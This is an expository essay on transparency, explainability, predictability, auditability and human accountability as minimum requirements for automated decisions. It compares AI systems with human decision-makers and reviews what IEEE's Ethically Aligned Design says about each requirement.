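# Transparency, explainability, predictability, auditability and human accountability as minimum requirements for AI decisions, and IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design

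## The five requirements and where the list comes from

Banks, insurers, employers and public offices now use software for many decisions that staff used to make, such as whether to grant a mortgage or stop a benefit. A common view in AI ethics is that any such decision must meet at least five requirements. It must be transparent, explainable, predictable and auditable, and an identifiable person or organisation must answer for it. These requirements appear, in varying combinations, in company principles, government declarations and *Ethically Aligned Design*, a treatise on ethical autonomous systems from an initiative of the IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers.

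Much of the software is machine-learned. In an ordinary program, a person writes the rules, such as refusing a loan to anyone whose debts exceed half a year's income. For a machine-learned system, developers instead gather past cases, such as old loan applications with a note of who repaid, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the system until its outputs fit those cases well. Then they give it new applicants. The regularities the procedure picked up are spread across what may be millions of numbers, and the developers may be unable to read a rule out of them. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a set of principles from an organisation of mostly wealthy states, in its current wording covers any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

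An output of this kind may be the decision itself or advice to a person who decides. *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* (2022), by the ICO, the British data protection regulator, separates fully automated decisions from those with a "human in the loop". A system that stops a benefit without an official looking at the file makes a fully automated decision. A loan officer who uses a credit score from an AI system makes an AI-assisted one. The duty to inform still applies when a person decides. Under the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, the organisation should then consider both what the system recommended and how the recommendation informed the person's decision.

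### The mortgage case

An early argument for most of the list starts from an imaginary bank. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, supposed that the bank uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. (Nick Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford, Eliezer Yudkowsky a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Cambridge University Press published Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter in 2014.) A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible, because the algorithm never sees an applicant's race, and that this blindness was part of the reason for installing it. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily. Then comes a test with ten real applicants whom a separate panel of human judges considers equally qualified, and the algorithm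 accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones. (If five of the ten were black and the bank had accepted five at random, it would have hit on exactly the five white applicants once in 252 tries.)

Whether anyone can find out what went wrong depends on the algorithm. With a complicated neural network (many simple calculations adjusted during training), it may be nearly impossible to learn why or even how the system is sorting people by race. With a decision tree (a chain of simple questions about the applicant), an auditor might discover that the algorithm uses the addresses of people who were born in, or once lived in, poor districts. Where race and address are correlated, deleting race from the form leaves most of the information about race in place.

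Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that a robot arm that must not crush bystanders raises new programming problems but no new ethical ones, just as a flame-retardant sofa raises none. Lending is different because it is mental work with a social side, and people already have expectations of whoever does it. An algorithm that takes over such work "inherits the social requirements", because the applicant has the same need for the house and the same interest in fair treatment whether a clerk or a computer refuses her. She would be badly off if every bank turned her down and nobody could discover the reason, even in principle.

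A critic could question the word "inherits", because some expectations may exist due to the failings of the people who used to do the job. A ban on accepting gifts from applicants, for example, guards against a temptation that software does not feel. Other expectations plainly belong to the job itself, since a rejected applicant needs to know what to put right whoever made the decision. Software may also have failings of its own that call for rules clerks did not need. Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not sort their criteria in this way. Their argument shows that anyone who wants to drop a requirement when a machine takes over must justify doing so, but not that every requirement still applies in the same form.

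### From six criteria to five

"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, lists six criteria: responsibility, transparency, auditability, incorruptibility, predictability and a tendency not to make innocent victims "scream with helpless frustration". It describes them as a small sample and by no means exhaustive. The exact list of five has no recognised author, and the paper's list is best read as an early statement that comes close to it.

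Transparency, auditability and predictability keep their names. Responsibility becomes human accountability, and the word "human" addresses a worry that Bostrom and Yudkowsky raise. They observe that bureaucrats often hide behind procedures that spread responsibility so thinly that no one person is to blame for the outcome, and that a machine's disinterested verdict could protect them even better. A button for overruling the machine does not solve the problem, because an official who presses it is personally blamed if the result is bad, while one who leaves it alone can blame the machine.

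The five requirements drop incorruptibility, by which the chapter means resistance to manipulation. In its example, an adversary might find a shape that, placed next to a pistol in airline luggage, stops a scanner from recognising the weapon. Later guidelines mostly treat this as a matter of security or robustness, which is reasonable, but the omission matters because openness and resistance to manipulation can conflict. A lender that tells applicants exactly which entries raise their score also tells dishonest applicants what to invent. Without incorruptibility, the list contains no requirement that weighs against more disclosure.

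Explainability and human accountability together replace the earlier item about helpless victims, because much of a victim's helplessness comes from being given no reasons for a decision and having nobody to complain to.

The list adds explainability to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's criteria. They describe a system that is transparent to a programmer's inspection, but a decision tree that the bank's programmer can read does not explain the decision to an applicant who never sees the tree and could not follow it if she did.

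### What the applicant can ask

Transparency is honest information about a system and its decisions, given to a particular group in a form that group can use. The rejected applicant asks, "What sort of system assessed me, and what did it know about me?" This definition is close to the one in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes a draft IEEE standard. The paper requires honesty, so false or deceptive information does not count. It also requires a named audience, because the engineer who repairs a robot and the person who lives with it need different information. It acknowledges that the research literature has no agreed definition and offers its own as a workable one.

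Explainability is the degree to which someone can give a non-expert the reasons for a particular decision. Here the applicant wants to know why the bank refused them and what would have changed its decision. Winfield and colleagues treat explainability as the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts. It still deserves a separate place in the list, because a bank could publish a full technical description of its model without giving any applicant a reason. The reason must also be the real one. A bank's letter might cite a short credit history when the refusal was actually due to an old address. Researchers call an explanation faithful only if it gives the factors that actually produced the decision.

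Predictability is the degree to which people can know in advance how a system will decide, or where it will fail. An applicant might ask whether they could have known the outcome before applying, or whether someone with the same file would get the same answer next month. Bostrom and Yudkowsky want algorithms to be predictable to the people they govern, so that those people can plan their lives, much as contracts depend on courts that follow precedent. Later in the chapter, however, they use the chess computer Deep Blue to argue that programmers may have to give up predicting a system's individual moves.

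Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can check a system and its past decisions against a stated criterion. It determines, for example, whether someone who does not work for the bank can find out if it treats black and white applicants alike. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes auditability from both transparency and explainability, because a system can be independently evaluated against set standards whether or not it is transparent. The mortgage case partly supports this. The test with ten applicants exposed the disparity without anyone having to look inside the algorithm, but the auditor needed a model that a person can read to trace the disparity to the old addresses.

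Human accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must justify the decision, submit to judgment on it and face consequences if it was wrong. The ICO's *The principles to follow* tells organisations to make someone inside the organisation ultimately responsible for a system's explainability, and to designate a capable human contact with whom people can query or contest a decision. A contact who can only repeat a refusal would not satisfy the definition, because nobody would have justified the decision.

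### A floor under each requirement

Calling the five requirements "minimum" means that a system must reach the lowest acceptable level on each one, however well it does on the others. An average would let a high score on one requirement make up for a low score on another. Suppose one bank's system scores ten out of ten on everything except human accountability, where it scores zero, and a rival's system scores six on all five. The first has the higher average, eight against six, but if the minimum for each requirement is five, it fails and the rival passes. These numbers are only illustrative, since no real measure puts the five on a common scale. Separate minimums are preferable because the shortfalls do different kinds of harm. An applicant who has a flawless explanation of a wrongful refusal, but nobody obliged to correct it, isn't helped by an even better explanation.

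How high to set these minimums is a separate question, and the answer surely varies with the stakes. Winfield and colleagues make this point about safety evidence, where a car's autopilot has to meet a much higher standard than a program that recommends music.

A serious objection to minimum requirements is that they can make decisions less accurate. If the model that best predicts repayment is one nobody can understand, requiring explainability may force a bank to use a less accurate one, and some people who would have repaid will be denied loans. Someone who allows trade-offs can weigh that loss against the value of giving applicants reasons, but someone who insists on minimum requirements has to accept it or show that an understandable model would predict as well. Bostrom and Yudkowsky write only that their criteria "must be considered" in any algorithm meant to replace human judgment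 of social functions, which is a weaker demand than requiring an algorithm to satisfy them all.

Official texts also differ on whether such requirements are minimums. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which outside experts drafted, lists seven requirements that a system should meet to count as trustworthy, and these read like minimums. The OECD asks for plain information about the factors behind an output only "where feasible and useful". Under that wording, a lender whose model can't be interpreted could argue that the duty to explain does not apply, even though the applicant most needs an explanation in that case.

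### How widely guidelines share the list

Between about 2016 and 2019, companies, ministries and professional bodies issued many AI ethics guidelines. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 of them, including two versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*, and sorted their contents into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (doing no harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

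These counts support the five requirements less evenly than it appears from the headline figure, because the survey's "transparency" category also includes explainability, interpretability and disclosure. The table shows where each of the five fits in the survey, the European experts' seven requirements and the OECD's five principles. The other four European requirements are human agency and oversight, privacy, fairness, and societal and environmental well-being.

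| Requirement | Jobin and colleagues | European Commission | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A principle of its own, 73 of 84 | A requirement of its own | One principle together with explainability |
| Explainability | Part of transparency | Part of transparency | One principle together with transparency |
| Predictability | No item | No item; nearest is "reliable and reproducible", under technical robustness and safety | No item; nearest is robustness |
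| Auditability | No item; audits appear as a means to other principles | Part of accountability | No item; nearest is traceability, under accountability |
| Human accountability | Part of responsibility, 60 of 84 | A requirement of its own, with redress | A principle of its own |

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), a larger survey covering 200 documents from 37 countries, gives much the same picture. It first listed auditability separately, then merged it with transparency and explainability into one of 17 groups of principles. Predictability is not among the 17, so the case for requiring it rests mainly on arguments like Bostrom and Yudkowsky's, and hardly at all on a consensus among guidelines.

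Guidelines that use the same word may still impose different duties. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents rarely define responsibility or accountability, and that they variously name developers, designers, institutions or whole industries as the party who must answer. Some allow for holding the AI itself accountable, while others restrict accountability to humans. The proposed remedies also vary by type of organisation. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations are the main advocates of audits, while technical solutions come mostly from companies.

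Fairness, the second most common principle in the survey, is not among the five. A lender could announce that it refuses everyone from certain districts, explain each refusal truthfully, apply the rule without exception, open its records to inspectors and name the director responsible. It would arguably meet all five requirements and still treat people unjustly. Jobin and colleagues cite a view that transparency is not an ethical principle in itself but enables or impairs other principles. The same is largely true of the other four. The requirements make an injustice easier to find and contest, but someone still has to supply the standard for deciding what is unjust.

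Corrêa and colleagues classed 98% of the documents in their sample as soft law, meaning guidance without legal force, and found practical tools for carrying out the principles in only 2%. The OECD's principles are not legally binding either, although the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the European Union, when it last revised the text.

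## What is expected of human decision-makers, and whether AI should meet the same standard

Bostrom and Yudkowsky say their criteria already "apply to humans performing social functions". This is nearly right for judges, mostly wrong for jurors, and somewhere in between for loan officers. Anyone who calls the five requirements a minimum for AI therefore has to say which people AI should be compared with, and whether the standard is the written rules for those people or how they actually behave.

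Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) write in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* that a democratic public expects a judge, custody officer or social worker to follow shared principles such as impartiality and lawfulness, and expects challenged decisions to receive real oversight. Most decisions never get such a review. On this account, people accept them because they have grounds to trust the decision-maker and the means to act if they lose that trust.

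### The rules that already bind people

Courts come closest to transparency, because they apply published law and usually hear cases in public. A benefits office works from published rules on who qualifies, although the internal guidance its staff follow may be harder to obtain. A private lender can keep most of its credit policy confidential, and an employer may choose between candidates on criteria that nobody wrote down.

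Human decision-makers must give reasons in some settings but not in others. Judges explain their rulings, at length in serious cases, partly because a losing party can't properly appeal without knowing the grounds. American federal agencies must usually state briefly why they deny a written application. English common law doesn't generally require officials to give reasons, but many statutes do, and so do courts where fairness calls for it. Stewart (2026) points out in *Beyond Explanation* that American consumer credit law already makes companies disclose adverse decisions and provide a way to dispute them. A jury in England or the United States normally announces its verdict without explanation, and the law largely keeps its deliberations secret. Job applicants mostly have no right to learn why a private employer turned them down.

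In common-law courts, predictability comes largely from *stare decisis*, the principle that judges follow earlier rulings on the same point. Bostrom and Yudkowsky take this principle as their model for predictable algorithms. They note that an engineer may find it incomprehensible, since it ties the future to the past while technology keeps improving, but they answer that the law's job is to let people plan, not necessarily to optimise society.

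The analogy between legal precedent and software is weaker than it seems. A model trained on old loan files also draws on past cases, but it reproduces their overall pattern, including mistakes, and applicants cannot look up a past case that governs their own. Courts publish the reasons behind a precedent, so a lawyer can read the earlier judgment, argue that the new case is or is not like it, and see when a higher court overrules it. A bank that retrains its model may reverse the answer to an identical file without announcing any change. Keeping the model fixed would avoid that but leave known errors in place, much as courts do when they stand by a bad precedent. Precedent also guides only part of what judges do, since it settles points of law but leaves much of sentencing and nearly all weighing of evidence to individual judgment. Jury verdicts set no precedent, and loan officers have at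 most a credit manual to follow.

Outsiders check human decisions through records, appeals and inspections. Courts keep transcripts, agencies keep case files, and bank examiners read loan files. Investigators of housing discrimination also send out matched pairs of testers, who differ in race but report the same income and work, and compare how they are treated. Appeals are a more limited check than their reputation suggests. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, observe that higher courts interfere with a judge's discretion only within narrow limits, are reluctant to overturn findings about a witness's credibility, and often hear only appellants who first obtain permission.

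Human accountability takes a different form in each job. A judge signs and justifies a judgment, and a higher court may reverse it, but American judges are immune from suits for damages over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. An agency is responsible for its civil servants' mistakes and a bank for its loan officers' mistakes, and the employees themselves may face discipline. Nobody holds jurors accountable for an honest but mistaken verdict.

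There are good reasons for some of these exemptions. Secrecy lets jurors speak frankly, and immunity lets judges rule against powerful people. Neither reason applies to a scoring program, so the law's leniency toward juries is a weak argument for leniency toward software.

### How well people report their own reasons

When officials must explain a decision, the reasons they give may not include what led to it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a classic experiment, presented to participants as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and virtually all denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it.

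In another of their experiments, which is closer to hiring, students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke with a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half saw him behave coldly. Most who saw the warm version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, while most of the others found them irritating. Both groups denied that how much they liked him had affected these ratings. The students who saw the cold version claimed the reverse, that his accent and manner had made them dislike him. A recruiter who made this mistake could sincerely write "poor communication skills" about a candidate he merely disliked.

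Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about themselves. They add that the attempt largely failed, because their own predictions of the effects were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. They found the stocking result by accident, while trying to influence shoppers with smells. A more serious limit is that the shoppers lacked criteria, a file and the prospect of an appeal, all of which might discipline an official's reasoning.

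*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study are wrong about what introspection should be able to tell us. For instance, a shopper may know that she picked a pair because it seemed the best made, without knowing why it seemed so. This view leaves people with a good deal of self-knowledge, but it does little for someone refused a loan, who needs to know what made her file look worse than another applicant's.

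In experiments on "choice blindness", people defend choices they never made. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* recounts the first of them. Participants saw 15 pairs of female faces, chose the more attractive face in each pair and explained their choice. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. They missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, researchers compared the wording of explanations for real and swapped choices and found no significant difference on measures such as certainty and specificity.

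Newer work casts doubt on whether people really miss the swaps. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version with 64 participants, swapped eight of 30 choices and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not participants reported the swap, and participants had noticed swaps that they did not report at the time. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often detect the swap but hesitate to say so, for social or other reasons. Some of their comparisons involve very few people, since only 11 participants in the first experiment had data for the trials without a report.

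If Grassi and colleagues are right, people know their own minds better than the older experiments implied. But participants in their study still explained choices they knew they had not made. A fluent explanation can be unfaithful whether the person giving it is insincere or mistaken, and software that generates explanations can have the same fault.

### Like cases, different outcomes

The consistency of human decision-makers is easier to measure than their sincerity. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) gave 50 American federal judges the same reports on a set of offenders and asked what sentences they would impose. For one man convicted of extortion, the answers ranged from three years in prison to twenty years plus a $65,000 fine. The judges worked on paper without meeting the offenders, and nobody's liberty depended on their answers.

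Similar gaps appear in real cases. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) studied American asylum decisions, including 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. The judges decided different cases, so some of the gap could come from differences between those cases. But clerks assigned the cases largely at random, and these applicants all came from one country, so it is unlikely that one judge drew nearly all the strong claims.

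The most famous and most disputed study of human inconsistency is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011). It examined 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole, by eight Israeli judges who took two meal breaks a day. At the start of a session, the judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time. The share fell toward zero as the session went on, then jumped back to about 65% after the break. The obvious reading was that tired or hungry judges fall back on the easy answer of leaving the prisoner where he is.

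*Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, 2011) objected that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who win much less often, tended to come last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) showed by simulation that sensible timekeeping could produce much of the drop in favourable rulings. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes, against five for refusals, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will end each session with a run of refusals.

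Hunger may have played a part, but the study is too weak to support the popular claim that whether a judge has eaten determines who goes free. The question is hard to settle because nobody can bring the same prisoner before the same judge twice, once when the judge is hungry and once after a meal, with the judge remembering nothing of the first hearing. An equivalent test on a computer program takes seconds.

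### The dispute over a double standard

Zerilli and colleagues draw on research of this kind to argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistic standard. When an official explains a decision, she gives practical reasons: what she believed, what she was trying to achieve and which factors weighed most. She isn't asked to describe the underlying brain processes, and she couldn't if she were. Yet many proposals would have AI systems reveal their inner workings. One of their examples is the 2017 draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, which raised the possibility of systems that provide data "illuminating the cognitive processes leading to" their conclusions. Another is a House of Lords committee, which in 2018 called it unacceptable to deploy a system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions, even if that meant delaying deployment.

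They think rules like these could keep accurate tools out of medicine or the courts for failing to meet a standard that human decision-makers are never held to. They want AI decisions to be explained in terms of practical reasons too. In one of their examples, a motor insurer tells a customer that her night driving counted against her, and that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

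Zerilli and colleagues want the standard to rise with the stakes, whether a human or an AI decides. They would require regular independent reviews of performance for parole decisions, while a certificate at the outset might be enough for ranking web pages. They also concede that stricter rules for AI would probably be justified if it became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

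Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard with two arguments. The first starts from Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. Its stabilising software relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. In the language of practical reasons, the software "believed" that the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to correct it. That description doesn't help engineers prevent another crash, because they need to know the design. People have a design too, but nobody can read it in such detail or rewrite it at will. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that because engineers can do both with software, they bear more responsibility for what it does.

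Their second argument is that some systems have no practical reasons to report. An image classifier might combine 1,200 pixel values into intermediate quantities that people have no words for. Any plain-language account of how it reached its result is then an approximation, with no guarantee that it is faithful.

Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify who the explanation is for. A refused borrower needs practical reasons and would gain little from a diagram of the model, but a crash investigator needs the diagram. The hard case is a system for which nobody can give the borrower a practical reason that accurately reflects how the decision was made. Such a system seems to fail the standard that Zerilli and colleagues propose, because a loan officer who could only point to "the overall pattern of the file" would fail it too. They could reply that an officer's stated reasons may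 also be inaccurate, and the stocking study lends this some support. But checking officers more closely would be at least as reasonable a response to that problem as checking software less.

### Scale, familiarity, punishment and testing

A loan officer may see a few hundred applicants a year, whereas one program can make decisions about millions of people. Zerilli and colleagues answer that supreme courts and heads of government affect millions too, and that wider reach raises the stakes whether the decision-maker is a human or a machine. That is fair, but it implies that a credit model used by every large lender should meet the standards of a supreme court rather than those of a loan officer. Those standards are demanding, since supreme courts hear argument in public, publish their reasons and print their dissents.

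The answer also leaves out correlated error. Suppose that each of five lenders wrongly refuses 10% of sound applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same sound applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five rely on one model, the chance is 1 in 10. Human errors are never fully independent, since loan officers can share a prejudice, but the inconsistency that makes human decisions hard to predict also gives a rejected applicant a reason to try another lender. A shared model removes that reason. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's applicant, whom no bank in the world will accept, is the extreme case.

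Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people may be no more transparent than machines but argues that their hidden processes differ. Human minds evolved slowly under similar conditions and resemble one another, so their hidden processes go wrong in fairly familiar ways. AI systems change fast and differ in their data and goals. Hill expects human racism to stay predictable, but thinks an opaque system could develop new forms of discrimination and new ways of concealing them. Hill denies that greater caution toward AI is a double standard, because people who were as varied and changeable as AI systems would deserve the same caution.

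Hill offers no measurements, and the Miami asylum figures suggest that human judgment is less uniform than the argument assumes. The sense of familiarity is also partly an illusion. Bonezzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, asked 400 people how well they understood how a judge or an algorithm assesses a prisoner's risk of reoffending. Among participants who had read that even ordinary people do this well, average understanding on a seven-point scale was 4.64 for the judge and 3.96 for the algorithm. After participants wrote out the process step by step, the averages fell to 3.26 and 3.23. In a similar experiment on medical scans, the initial gap disappeared when people first listed ways in which they differed from a radiologist. People apparently project their own reasoning onto others. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial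 intelligence*, also found that people overestimate how well they understand human doctors' decisions.

A narrower version of Hill's argument still holds. People may overestimate how well they understand a judge's thinking and yet be right that no judge will refuse parole because of a smudge on a scanned form.

Punishment is another supposed difference, since a judge can lose office and a banker can lose a job, but penalties cannot deter software. Zerilli and colleagues reply that penalties exist to correct motives that lead people astray, and that machines have no such motives. That is true of the program, but the organisation behind it can have them. An insurer may profit from a model that rejects too many valid claims, and a fine still deters the insurer. This is a reason to keep a person or organisation answerable, but little reason to require fuller explanations from AI than from people.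 An essay on Verfassungsblog, a site for debate on constitutional law, recommends keeping the existing human standard of explanation when public agencies use AI. The agency then remains fully responsible for the decision however it was made, and people can question the decision in ordinary language.

The best argument for holding software to a higher standard than people is that software can meet one. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) starts from the difficulty of proving that a person has discriminated. A manager accused of rejecting women may lie about his reasons or may not know them. With an algorithm, an investigator can change one feature of an application, run it again and see whether the result changes. The paper also distinguishes the "trainer", a program that learns from past data, from the "screener" it produces, which scores the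 applicants. Records can show which data the trainer received and what it was set to predict. If a company set it to find the salespeople with the highest revenues, a court can ask whether that was a reasonable goal. Where staff can override the screener, records can show each time they did.

The only way to find out what a program will do is to run it, so reading the code would not be enough. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore want the law to make companies store all components, including the training data, and open them to examination. They warn that discrimination could become even harder to detect if algorithm design stays unregulated.

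A lawyer can cross-examine a human decision-maker but not an algorithm. Stewart's collection of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions suggests that the success of a challenge depends heavily on access to evidence. Among cases that had ended, challengers won 101 of the 109 where they had at least some access and 1 of the 11 where they had none. Stewart warns that this difference almost certainly reflects which disputes reach court. For that reason, and because a single researcher coded every case, the figures can't show that access would have won the cases that failed without it.

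Software is easier to test than people are, which is a reason to hold it to a stricter standard of auditability. Auditors should also check whether the stated reason for a decision is the real one, which is rarely possible with a judge. But ease of testing does not justify longer or more technical letters to refused applicants. Privacy also supports stricter auditing of software, because people have a claim to protection from intrusive examination that machines do not, as Günther and Kasirzadeh mention in passing.

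Holding AI to a stricter standard than people can do harm where the people make worse decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues cite earlier research on pre-trial release in New York, which found that judges using an algorithm's ranking of defendants by risk could in principle have jailed 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. A regulator who blocked such a tool for being opaque would leave those defendants with judges whose reasoning is no easier to inspect.

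### What the public asks for

Members of the public expect more explanation from algorithms than from human decision-makers. In three experiments with about 200 participants each, Bonezzi and colleagues asked how strongly people thought a decision-maker should have to explain itself, on a scale from one to seven. Ratings averaged 5.79 for an algorithm that assessed a car thief's risk of reoffending, against 5.17 for a judge. The difference was larger for screening job applicants (5.66 against 4.73 for a recruiter) and smaller for reading medical scans (5.77 against 5.43 for a radiologist). All six averages are above the midpoint, so participants wanted a good deal of explanation from people too.

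Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to choose between three kinds of AI of equal accuracy. The first could not accurately explain how it reached its output. The second could, but reasoned in an unfamiliar way. The third, humanlike system explained itself accurately and reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would. A statistically significant majority preferred the humanlike system in five of 16 areas, including bail, medical allocation and military targeting. In separate questions about self-driving cars and kidney transplants, more than half rated truthful explanations of the actual decision process as essential or very desirable. The wording may have influenced the choice between systems, since the description of the humanlike system praised its reasoning, while that of the unfamiliar one used the word "foreign". Nisbett and Wilson's evidence also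 suggests that many people fall short of the humanlike system's standard of thoughtful reasoning and accurate explanation.

People's opinions of AI and human decision-makers depend partly on which they consider first. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes an experiment in which more than 11,000 people in eight European countries rated how likely they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job. Participants worried more about human recruiters after considering AI systems, and less about AI after considering human recruiters. A survey that asks only about AI may therefore pick up fears that people would also have about recruiters if asked.

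People also value being able to negotiate a decision, which none of the five requirements covers. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants saw AI as good at applying rigid criteria but largely incapable of morally complex judgment. They also felt it lacked what the paper calls "negotiability", the chance to go beyond the formal criteria and work around the system. A loan officer who bends a rule after hearing an applicant's unusual story offers negotiability, but is less predictable as a result. Another applicant with the same file and a less sympathetic officer may see this as favouritism.

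The table compares people and AI on each requirement.

| Requirement | Human counterpart | Where AI can do better | Where it does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Published law and open hearings; little from private employers | Records can show the exact data and goal behind the system | Even its developers may be unable to state its rule |
| Explainability | Reasons from judges and many agencies and lenders; none from most juries | Testers can check whether a stated factor really changes the result | Some systems rely on quantities that match no ordinary reason |
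| Predictability | Precedent, guidelines and manuals | An unchanged program can treat identical files alike | Retraining can reverse an answer without notice, and the errors are less familiar |
| Auditability | Records, appeals, inspections and matched testers | Outsiders can run the same file again and again | Tests need access and stored records, and nobody can cross-examine a program |
| Human accountability | A named judge, an agency or a bank; no one for a jury's honest mistake | Records can show who overrode the system and when | Software cannot bear a penalty, so an organisation must answer for it |

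## What Ethically Aligned Design says about the five requirements

Zerilli and colleagues criticised several texts for expecting too much of machines, including the 2017 draft of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD). The first edition, published in 2019, is nearly 300 pages long and has chapters on subjects from classical ethics to law. It touches on all five requirements, but only transparency and accountability have their own principles, and the accountability principle is mostly about explanation.

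### Who wrote it and what force it has

IEEE launched its Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems in April 2016, hoping to get beyond both paranoia and uncritical admiration of the technology. Committees of volunteers, including engineers, lawyers, philosophers and company executives, wrote the chapters of Ethically Aligned Design. By the initiative's count, more than a thousand people from six continents took part. The volunteers thought "AI" was too vague, so they wrote "autonomous and intelligent systems", or A/IS, which covers both care robots and programs that diagnose disease.

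According to a disclaimer at the front of *Ethically Aligned Design*, its opinions are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect the official policy of IEEE or the authors' employers. It is therefore a mistake to cite the book as IEEE's position on AI, and a bigger one to cite it as an IEEE standard. It offers guidance for governments, businesses and the public, and there is no penalty for ignoring it.

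In IEEE's technical standards, "shall" marks a mandatory requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Seven of the eight principles in Ethically Aligned Design use "shall", but under the transparency principle the basis of a decision "should always be discoverable". "Should" is an odd word to use with "always", although the choice of verb has no formal effect in a treatise.

EAD has still been influential. It led to the IEEE 7000 series of standards, and its authors report that the European Commission's expert group named it as a major inspiration in the 2018 draft of its guidelines. Jobin and colleagues' survey also includes two versions of EAD. Because some guidelines borrow from others, agreement among them is weaker evidence than the counts suggest.

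### From four principles to eight

The list of principles grew from four to eight in a little over two years. IEEE's *General Principles*, a chapter of the first draft of December 2016, lists four: human benefit, responsibility, transparency, and education and awareness. The second draft, of December 2017, lists five: human rights, well-being, accountability, transparency and awareness of misuse. The first edition kept those five and added data agency (people's control over their own data), effectiveness and competence.

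Effectiveness is the addition that differs most from the usual five requirements. It obliges creators and operators to provide evidence that a system works and suits its purpose. None of the five requires this, so a lender could explain, record and take responsibility for every refusal while using a model that predicts repayment no better than chance. IEEE's committee on the principles recommends that creators define measures of success, make the results easy for users, certifiers and regulators to obtain, and give the margin of error for figures based on samples. For self-driving cars, it wants figures for each vehicle and for the whole fleet.

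Other changes affect who has to answer for a decision. The 2016 IEEE draft called on manufacturers to offer "programmatic-level accountability proving why a system operates in certain ways". The 2019 first edition instead calls for a way to divide blame, where necessary, among those who design, make and operate a system. Both versions recommend a register of AI systems. The draft only lists what to record, such as training data and algorithms, while the first edition also says the register should ensure that people can always find out who is legally responsible.

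### Whether the basis of a decision is always discoverable

Under Principle 5, transparency means that people can find out how and why a system reached a given decision. IEEE's committee also includes traceability, explainability and interpretability in the term, so EAD combines transparency and explainability, which the usual list treats as separate requirements. The committee expects different groups to need different kinds of transparency. Someone who lives with a care robot might press a "why-did-you-do-that button" and hear an explanation of what it just did. A certification body would see the algorithms and how the makers verified them. An accident investigator would get a secure record of sensor readings and internal states, like an aircraft's flight recorder. The committee concedes that transparency may take up a significant share of a system's development resources. Its main recommendation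 is to write standards with measurable levels of transparency, which led to IEEE 7001. Alan Winfield, the committee's founding chair, later became lead author of the paper describing the draft standard.

The committee names five audiences: users, creators (including those who validate and certify systems), accident investigators, people involved in legal proceedings, and the public. The refused mortgage applicant does not clearly belong to any of them. The bank is the user, and unless she sues, she has no better claim to information than any other member of the public. The Law chapter addresses this by adding a separate category for "decision subjects".

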